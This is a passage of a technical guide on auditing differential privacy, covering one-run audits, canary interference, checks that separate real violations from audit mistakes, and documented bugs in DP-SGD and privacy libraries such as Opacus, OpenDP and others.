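*Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (Xiang, Wang and Wang, 2025) closes the gap under the stronger assumption that errors on different canaries are independent. It treats each coin as a bit sent through a noisy channel and uses the curve to calculate the lowest possible error rate for reading that bit. With independent errors, a binomial distribution then bounds the total number of errors. In simulations with separate noise for each canary, the resulting privacy bounds were close to the true values. The paper also tests the method on a faulty version of DP-SGD that divided each gradient by the batch size before clipping it instead of afterwards,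 which left far too little noise. The method detected the fault at every claimed ε tested, while the method of Steinke and colleagues detected it only when the claimed ε was small.

The assumption of independent errors can cause false alarms, however, even if the coins are independent. The earlier program that publishes either its whole dataset or nothing is an example. If it publishes the dataset with probability 0.1, it has ε = 0 and δ = 0.1. In one run in ten, an auditor with 100 canaries gets all 100 right. If the errors were independent, each guess would be right 55% of the time, and 100 correct guesses would be practically impossible. A test at the 5% level that assumes independence would therefore raise a false alarm in at least 10% of runs. (A δ this large is unrealistic, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.)

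*Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, which shares three authors with the earlier paper, acknowledges that the earlier tight results hold only for independent guesses. It presents a method that allows dependence and reports tight bounds even for Gaussian noise with sampled batches. An auditor who uses the earlier formula must first show that the errors are independent. In a simple sum, they are independent if each canary has its own parameter and its own noise, but ordinary images in a neural network are not separated in this way.

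### Interference hides leaks

Canaries in the same model can also make one another harder to detect. Suppose the hospital publishes the exact number of patients with a diagnosis. Because the count has no noise, no finite ε holds for δ = 0. An auditor tosses a coin to decide whether to include each of 1,000 canaries, all of whom have the diagnosis. For any one canary, the other 999 tosses make the total vary with a standard deviation of about 16, so even the best guess about whether that canary was included is right only 51.3% of the time. In a multi-run audit with a single canary, the guess would always be right.

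This effect, called interference, cannot cause a false alarm in a test based on the one-run theorem. The theorem limits how well an attacker who knows every other coin can guess, and an attacker who knows less can do no better. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, prove that interference is one of three reasons why the best possible one-run audit can fall short of the true ε. The other two are that a mechanism may expose records only in rare runs, and that it may expose only a few records. For example, a program that publishes one randomly chosen record has no finite ε, but its output reveals nothing about most of the canaries, so an auditor who must make many guesses does little better than chance.

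Researchers disagree about how strictly to avoid interference. Xiang and colleagues call avoiding it an unquestioned design principle and say that a one-run audit needs at least as many independent sources of noise as canaries. In DP-SGD, an auditor can do this by planting gradients that each change a different parameter. But Keinan and colleagues got better results with more canaries than noise sources. In their audit of DP-SGD with 1,000 parameters, a claimed ε of 2 and 100 guesses, the average lower bound rose from 0.49 with one canary per parameter to 0.62 with eight, because the auditor had more canaries from which to pick the clearest cases. Beyond a certain number of canaries, interference outweighed this gain. The rule is therefore too strict as general advice, although the formula of Xiang and colleagues requires it.

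Keinan and colleagues also reduce interference by letting the auditor learn each coin after guessing it. If eight canaries share a parameter, the auditor may have to abstain on the first few, but can then subtract their known contributions and guess the later ones more confidently. Keinan and colleagues prove that this is valid. It works because the original theorem's coin-by-coin argument limits each guess even when the auditor knows the earlier coins. The auditor must still fix each guess before seeing the corresponding coin.

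Interference is harder to control when the auditor can insert only ordinary examples and see only the final model. Steinke and colleagues found that using too many canaries in this setting weakened the audit, which they attribute to the model's limited capacity to memorise them. Adding ordinary training data also weakened it. In *UniAud*, Liu and Xiong (2025) point out that the usual attack creates further dependence by ranking the canaries against each other, so one canary's score can change another's label. They replace the usual data with uncorrelated synthetic canaries and an artificial matching task, and compare each canary with itself. They report that one run then matches the best multi-run audits, which need thousands of runs. This method tests the training program and does not measure how much a model trained on real data leaks.

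*Detectability without Interference* (2026) selects canaries that are easy to detect but have little effect on each other. Its audits are stronger than those with earlier canary designs, but still weaker than multi-run audits. A one-run audit with a low bound may therefore have missed a leak that a multi-run audit would find, even if the auditor met every condition of the theorem.

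## Telling a real violation from a fault in the audit

A lower bound above the claimed ε can mean that the mechanism leaks too much or that the auditor made a mistake. Five checks, in this order, help to tell which:

1. Repeat the audit with fresh runs, keeping the datasets, attack and threshold exactly as they were.
2. Run the same audit script on a mechanism with an exactly known ε, such as randomised response.
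3. Run it on the original mechanism with the canary absent from both datasets.
4. Recompute ε for the code as it actually ran.
5. Look for the cause in the code.

The first three checks test the audit and need no knowledge of the developer's code.

### Checking the audit

Repeating the audit on fresh runs guards against false alarms caused by chance, including those that come from picking a threshold after seeing the scores. If the new lower bound on epsilon falls below the claimed value, the auditor has to report both results, because publishing only the higher one would again favor a chance finding. Fresh runs can't expose a systematic mistake in the audit, which recurs as reliably as a real leak.

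Auditing a mechanism with a known ε can expose some of those mistakes. Randomised response with a truth probability of 3/4 has ε = 1.10. With 10,000 runs per dataset, a correct audit script will typically report a lower bound of about 1.05. A script that uses base-2 logarithms will report 1.52, which must be wrong because it is more than the true ε. A script that uses the same random seed for every run will either keep the true answer every time or flip it every time. It has a three in four chance of keeping the answer, in which case 1,000 runs give ε ≥ 5.60. The test works only if the known mechanism goes through the same seeding, storage and scoring code as the real one.

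The auditor should also plant a fault in the known mechanism to learn whether the audit can detect it. *Let's Ask Gauss* did this with faults in DP-SGD's clipping, noise and sampling.

An auditor can check for a fault in the audit by removing the canary from the dataset that contains it and running the experiment again. The true ε for the pair is then 0, so any difference the attack finds comes from the experiment. For example, the auditor may have trained all the "with canary" models on one machine and the rest on another with a different numerical library. To catch this, the auditor should leave everything else about the two groups as it was.

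This test misses some faults. If both groups use the same fixed seed, they have the same noise as well as the same data, so their outputs are identical and the audit passes. It also passes if the auditor replaced a record when the claim covers only adding or removing one, because without a canary the two groups' data are the same and the mistake has no effect.

### Recomputing the claim

Next, the auditor calculates the accountant's ε for the noise, sampling, number of steps and adjacency used in the experiment. For example, 100 steps on the full dataset with noise of ten times the clipping threshold give ε = 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵. If the developer published that figure but the logs show 144 steps, the correct ε is about 5.4. A lower bound of 4.9 would then refute the published figure, and the extra steps would explain the discrepancy. But if the auditor's configuration file caused the extra steps,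 or the auditor changed the sampling, the result doesn't refute the developer's claim.

### Backpropagation Clipping

An audit of Backpropagation Clipping, a training method, is the best example of a sound claim. *Backpropagation Clipping for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Stevens, Ngong and colleagues, 2022) proposed the method as a variant of DP-SGD. A neural network computes each layer's gradient from the layer's inputs and an error signal from the next layer. The method clips each example's inputs to length C₁ and its error signal to length C₂, so one example can contribute at most C₁C₂ to the layer's gradient. It then adds Gaussian noise in proportion to that limit. The paper reported 98.7% accuracy on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits with ε = 0.07. The best earlier private method had reached 98.1% with a larger ε.

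Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, audited the released code at its most accurate settings, whose claimed guarantee was (0.21, 10⁻⁵)-differential privacy. They compared models trained on the 60,000 MNIST images with models trained on the same images plus one mislabelled digit. These datasets differ by one added record, which matches the sensitivity of C₁C₂ in the proof.

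The auditors chose the extra digit in a pilot study. For each of 25 test images, they trained 1,000 models with a mislabelled copy of the image. They also trained 1,000 models without any of these copies. They kept the image that gave the largest lower bound and added a checkerboard pattern in one corner to make it stand out more. In a second pilot, they trained 2,000 new models to choose the attack's threshold. The attack answers "member" if the model's loss on the digit is below 2.64. They discarded all the models from both pilots before the final test.

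The final audit used 100,000 models per dataset and produced 4,922 true positives and 174 false positives. With exact confidence limits and an error probability below 10⁻¹⁰, the TPR was at least 4.491% and the FPR at most 0.274%, so

ε ≥ ln((0.04491 − 0.00001)/0.00274) = 2.79.

This lower bound is 13 times the claimed ε. At 95% confidence, the same counts would give a lower bound of about 3.17. Tramèr and colleagues admit that they used an absurd number of models and say that 1,000 would have been enough to reject the claim at 99% confidence. That seems right, because with 500 models per dataset, the same rates would typically give 25 true positives, one false positive and a lower bound of about 0.6. They estimate that this smaller audit would take eight hours on one graphics processor.

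An auditor who looked only at membership advantage would have missed the violation in these counts. The advantage is 0.04922 − 0.00174 = 0.047, which is below the limit at ε = 0.21 under both the original bound of Yeom and colleagues (0.234) and the sharpest bound (0.105). A threshold chosen to maximize advantage might have revealed the violation. If the losses were Gaussian with equal spread, these error rates would put the two group means 1.27 standard deviations apart, and a threshold halfway between them would give an advantage of about 0.47, above both limits.

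Tramèr and colleagues then found the cause. The code trained on the average loss over a batch, so each example's error signal was already divided by the batch size of 4,096 when the program clipped it. One example could still contribute up to C₁C₂ to the batch gradient, but the code set the sensitivity to C₁C₂ divided by the batch size, as if the division came after the clipping. As a result, it added only 1/4,096 of the noise it needed. With the correct sensitivity, the formula of Stevens and colleagues guarantees only an ε of about 17,000 for that code, so the true ε lies between 2.79 and about 17,000.

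The developers agreed with the analysis and began correcting the noise, which made the model much less accurate. The proof itself had been correct. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier programs with very similar mistakes. They suggest a test for this kind of mistake that needs no attack. If one example can change the batch gradient by at most s, the gradient of a batch of B examples can't be longer than B × s. In the faulty code, with C₁ = 1 and C₂ = 0.01, that limit was 0.01, and real gradients exceeded it.

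### Other bugs in private training

Nasr and colleagues planted three faults in DP-SGD and audited single steps with a claimed ε of 1.27. Each fault resembles mistakes programmers have made.

One faulty version of the program clipped the average gradient of a batch instead of each example's gradient. Every audit method detected the fault, but the usual formula gave a lower bound below 10, while testing the whole trade-off curve gave one above 35. A reader who saw only the smaller figure might think that some privacy remained.

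Another version drew its noise from only 100 possible seeds. The usual formula missed this fault, and the whole-curve test found it. Noise with only 100 possible values isn't Gaussian, though, so the test can refute the claimed curve but can't give a valid ε for the faulty program. A published example for JAX, a numerical library, had a related bug that reused a seed for different groups of model parameters, so someone could cancel the noise by subtracting one group's from another's.

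The remaining version added too little noise. The whole-curve test detected this violation when the true ε was 1.57, while the other methods missed it even at 2.17. Nasr and colleagues chose their thresholds using the same data they scored, so a small margin such as 1.57 against 1.27 is less reliable than 35 against 1.27. They also warn that auditing single steps would probably miss a bug in how batches are sampled.

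Sometimes the code implements the algorithm correctly, but the algorithm's privacy analysis is wrong. Xiang and colleagues mention a refinement of DP-SGD that seemed to perform surprisingly well until others showed that its analysis was incorrect.

### Rounding errors in the noise

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a noise generator can produce some values and not others. Suppose the hospital's program adds Laplace noise of scale 2 to its count, but the noise can only be a multiple of 0.3. If the program publishes 102.1, the true count could be 100, because 2.1 is a multiple of 0.3, but it couldn't be 101, because 1.1 isn't. No finite ε holds for this program with δ = 0. But an attack that compares the published number with a threshold will still measure an ε of about 0.5, which matches the hospital's claim. To expose the fault, the auditor has to test the set of numbers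 that the program can publish under only one of the two counts.

Careful developers make such errors too. *Detection and Resolution of Periodic Artifacts in OpenDP's Discrete Laplace Sampler* (2026) describes regular patterns in the noise from a widely used open-source library. The investigators traced the fault to a small routine that draws yes-or-no answers with a given probability, and OpenDP's developers then found the bug in an outside library for arithmetic with fractions. The measured privacy loss appeared to exceed the e^ε limit, and either of two corrections brought it back within the limit. The developers have since released a patch and added more statistical tests.

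### Dividing by a number that depends on the data

Some violations come from a small difference between the program and the algorithm in the proof. Wang and colleagues examine one in DP-SGD, the division of the noisy gradient sum by a batch size.

Dividing the noisy gradient sum by a constant would be harmless, but many programs divide it by the expected batch size, Nq, where N is the number of training records and q is the sampling rate. Adding a record changes the divisor to (N + 1)q, which slightly shrinks both the gradients and the noise. Other programs divide by the actual batch size, which also depends on whether the batch contains the canary.

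An attacker can use this to detect a record without looking for its gradient. Suppose every batch contains the whole dataset, which has either four records or five. Dividing by the batch size leaves noise that is 20% smaller with five records than with four. An attacker who knows the records can subtract their gradients and measure the spread of the remaining noise. A model with 100 parameters gives 100 noise values, enough to measure the spread to within about 7%. With 26,010 parameters, the precision is 0.4%, and the attacker can be practically certain which dataset was used. Adding more noise doesn't help, because the spread is still 20% smaller with five records.

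Wang and colleagues tested single training steps of four published methods on datasets of four and five images, with 10,000 trials per audit. At 95% confidence, all four methods leaked more than the guarantee for the noisy sum allows. Cebere and colleagues had earlier audited Opacus, Meta's library for private training. They measured an ε of about 2.5 on a small dataset when the accountant gave 1.2, but found no such gap on large datasets.

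Three of the methods behind the four results had been released with versions of Opacus that divided by something other than what their papers described. Wang and colleagues reimplemented these methods with version 0.15.0 to match the papers, so those results show a fault in the methods as described but don't show one in the code people downloaded. They also tested one method, DP-FETA, with its original Opacus version, and the leak again exceeded the guarantee.

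They also read the relevant Opacus file in every version from 0.9.0 to 1.5.4. With the default settings and random batches, these are the divisors:

| Opacus version | Divisor |
|---|---|
| 0.12.0–0.13.0 | Actual batch size |
| 0.14.0–0.15.0 | Nq |
| 1.0.0–1.5.4 | Nq, rounded down |

The paper's introduction places the rounding in version 1.5, but its detailed list and experiments place it in version 1.0. Version 1.5.4 also has a setting that sums the gradients without dividing, which matches the proof.

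Because the divisor is rounded down, the problem arises only at certain dataset sizes. With q = 0.005, adding a record leaves the divisor unchanged at 199 of every 200 sizes. Going from 140,199 records to 140,200 raises it from 700 to 701, a change of 0.14%. A model with 1,485,217 parameters has over 1.3 million directions in which no record's gradient points, so its updates contain only noise in those directions. An attacker can use them to measure the spread of the noise to within 0.06%, so a single update already gives a strong hint about which dataset was used, and training makes 200 updates. Wang and colleagues likewise calculate a weaker guarantee for this pair of datasets, though they did not audit it.

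These are true violations of a published add/remove guarantee, because it has to hold for datasets of every size. They would not violate a substitution guarantee, which compares datasets of the same size. Wang and colleagues also caution that their audits cover only one step and a handful of records. A wrong guarantee for one step invalidates the proof for the whole of training, but it doesn't show that the total ε is too low.

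Dividing by the expected batch size is still current practice. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) reports that its own training code divides by the expected batch size. A developer can avoid the problem by fixing the divisor in advance, without looking at the data.

### Shuffled batches with the wrong accountant

The usual accountant assumes Poisson sampling, in which each record is sampled independently. This is slow for large datasets, so most programs shuffle the records instead. Opacus is a rare exception that offers Poisson sampling. According to *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (2024), most programs that shuffle still report the ε for Poisson sampling. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) finds the same mismatch in state-of-the-art models.

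To see how large the error can be, suppose one pass has 10,000 batches, and after each batch the program reports whether it contained the canary, using randomised response with ε = 8. Each answer has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being wrong. In the dataset without the canary, a null record takes its place.

With Poisson sampling at a rate of 1 in 10,000, the whole list of answers has an ε of about 2.8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The canary has a 37% chance of being in no batch, so a list of 10,000 "no" answers is weak evidence about whether it was in the data. With shuffling, the canary is always in exactly one batch, so the list can be all "no" only if the answer for that batch is wrong. An all-"no" list then has a probability of 0.035 without the canary and 0.0000117 with it, which gives ε ≥ 8.0, nearly three times the published 2.8.

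With the Gaussian noise used in real training, shuffling doesn't always leak more than Poisson sampling. *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024) cites a single-pass analysis which found that shuffling can leak significantly more when the noise is small. An auditor who finds that a program shuffles its data but reports an ε calculated for Poisson sampling can therefore say at once that the accounting is wrong. To report a violation of that ε, the auditor must also show that the program leaks more than that ε allows. If the developer wrote that the ε assumes Poisson sampling, the statement is correct but doesn't apply to the model. Google's TensorFlow Privacy library prints a reminder of this assumption with its results.

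### Replaying the code with the same randomness

An auditor with access to the code can look for such mismatches directly. Cebere and colleagues built a tool, Re:cord-play, that runs a program on two neighbouring datasets. During the first run, it records every call to a noise-adding function, including the input, settings, output and state of the random number generator. During the second run, it compares the new inputs with the recorded ones and makes each function return its recorded output.

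The noisy results are then the same in both runs, so the rest of the program should behave identically. If it takes a different branch or uses a different setting, private data has reached a part of the code that should not depend on it. The inputs to the noise-adding functions may differ, but by no more than the code's declared sensitivity.

In one of their examples, a program doubles a count before adding noise but declares a sensitivity of 1. On datasets of three and four records, the doubled counts are 6 and 8. The difference of 2 exceeds the declared sensitivity, so the tool reports an error after two runs and identifies the function call. The program's claimed ε is 1, but its actual ε is 2. An audit of its outputs would typically need about 100 runs on each dataset to refute the claim, and it would not show where the mistake was.

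Cebere and colleagues found faults in eight of the 12 libraries they examined. These are some of them:

| Library | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK | Clips the data, then computes a covariance from the unclipped data | One outlier can shift the result without limit |
| Synthcity | Sets the noise to zero for some settings | The program releases the exact value |
| Diffprivlib | Ignores a feature's upper limit when computing sensitivity | For values from 0 to 10, sensitivity is 0 instead of 100 |
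| Private-PGM | Declares a sensitivity of 2 instead of 4 | A selection step can leak twice its ε |
| MOSTLY AI | Runs two private steps but counts one | The cost is 2ε instead of ε |
| dpmm | Takes the range of possible values from the data | One large value changes the range |
| Opacus | Computes the batch size from the number of records | The divisor reveals the size of the dataset |

The Private-PGM fault appeared when developers moved the code to a new package; the original research code had the correct value. The tool also showed that many libraries mishandle infinite values and NaN ("not a number"). Every ordinary comparison with NaN is false, so a check for values above the clipping limit lets NaN through.

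The headline count of 13 privacy violations is slightly too high, because one of the faults, in SmartNoise SQL, makes the software report too much privacy loss. That wastes the user's privacy budget but doesn't expose anyone. But Cebere and colleagues stopped at the first bug they found in each implementation, so there may well be more.

A replay can also miss violations, because it tests only the chosen pair of datasets and the path the program takes on them. The developer must mark the noise-adding functions and the values that should stay constant, and may forget some. The basic version also assumes that the noise-adding functions are correct. It would not detect a rounding error like the one in OpenDP's sampler, because it replaces the sampler's second output with the first.

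A second version, Re:cord-play-sample, tests untrusted functions by running each one many times. It estimates their privacy loss with a trained classifier and deliberately rounds the estimate up when it combines the results. This is sensible for finding bugs, but the final number isn't a lower bound on ε, so the estimate for a correct program could slightly exceed its claimed ε. An auditor who wants to publish a violation should confirm it with exact confidence limits on fresh runs.

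Even a clear error in a replay may not refute the claimed ε. For example, a program might read the exact number of records to size a progress bar that nobody outside sees. Cebere and colleagues call their tool sound because such code breaks the rule that private data should stay inside the noise-adding functions. But to claim a violation of ε, an auditor must show a difference in what the program releases.

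### What to disclose

A published claim of violation should let a reader repeat the calculation and judge what it applies to. It should give:

- the exact guarantee under test, including δ, the adjacency and where the developer stated it;
- the version of the code, preferably its commit hash, and every change the auditor made to it;
- the two datasets, the canary, the attack and the threshold, with an account of how the auditor chose them and on which runs;
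- the number of runs, the raw counts of true and false positives, the confidence level and the method for the limits;
- how many other canaries, attacks and mechanisms the auditor tried;
- the results of the five checks, including any that failed;
- the cause, if the auditor found it, and the developer's response.

The raw counts matter more than the final ε. Because Tramèr and colleagues published theirs, anyone can recompute the bound at another confidence level or check how an advantage test would have performed. Wang and colleagues published their version list with commit hashes, so readers can check whether their installed version has the problem.

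Auditors should claim only what their evidence supports. D'Silva and colleagues say that their counterexamples falsify the claimed guarantee "for the audited implementation", which leaves open whether the underlying algorithm is private. When the lower bound on ε stays below the claimed value, they call the result inconclusive. If the implementation doesn't match the proof's assumptions, as with shuffled batches, the auditor should state whether they measured more leakage than the claimed ε allows or only found that the published ε has no valid proof.

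Developers also need time to respond before the details become public. This helps protect the people in the data and gives the developers a chance to spot any mistake in the audit. Cebere and colleagues gave the maintainers 60 days.
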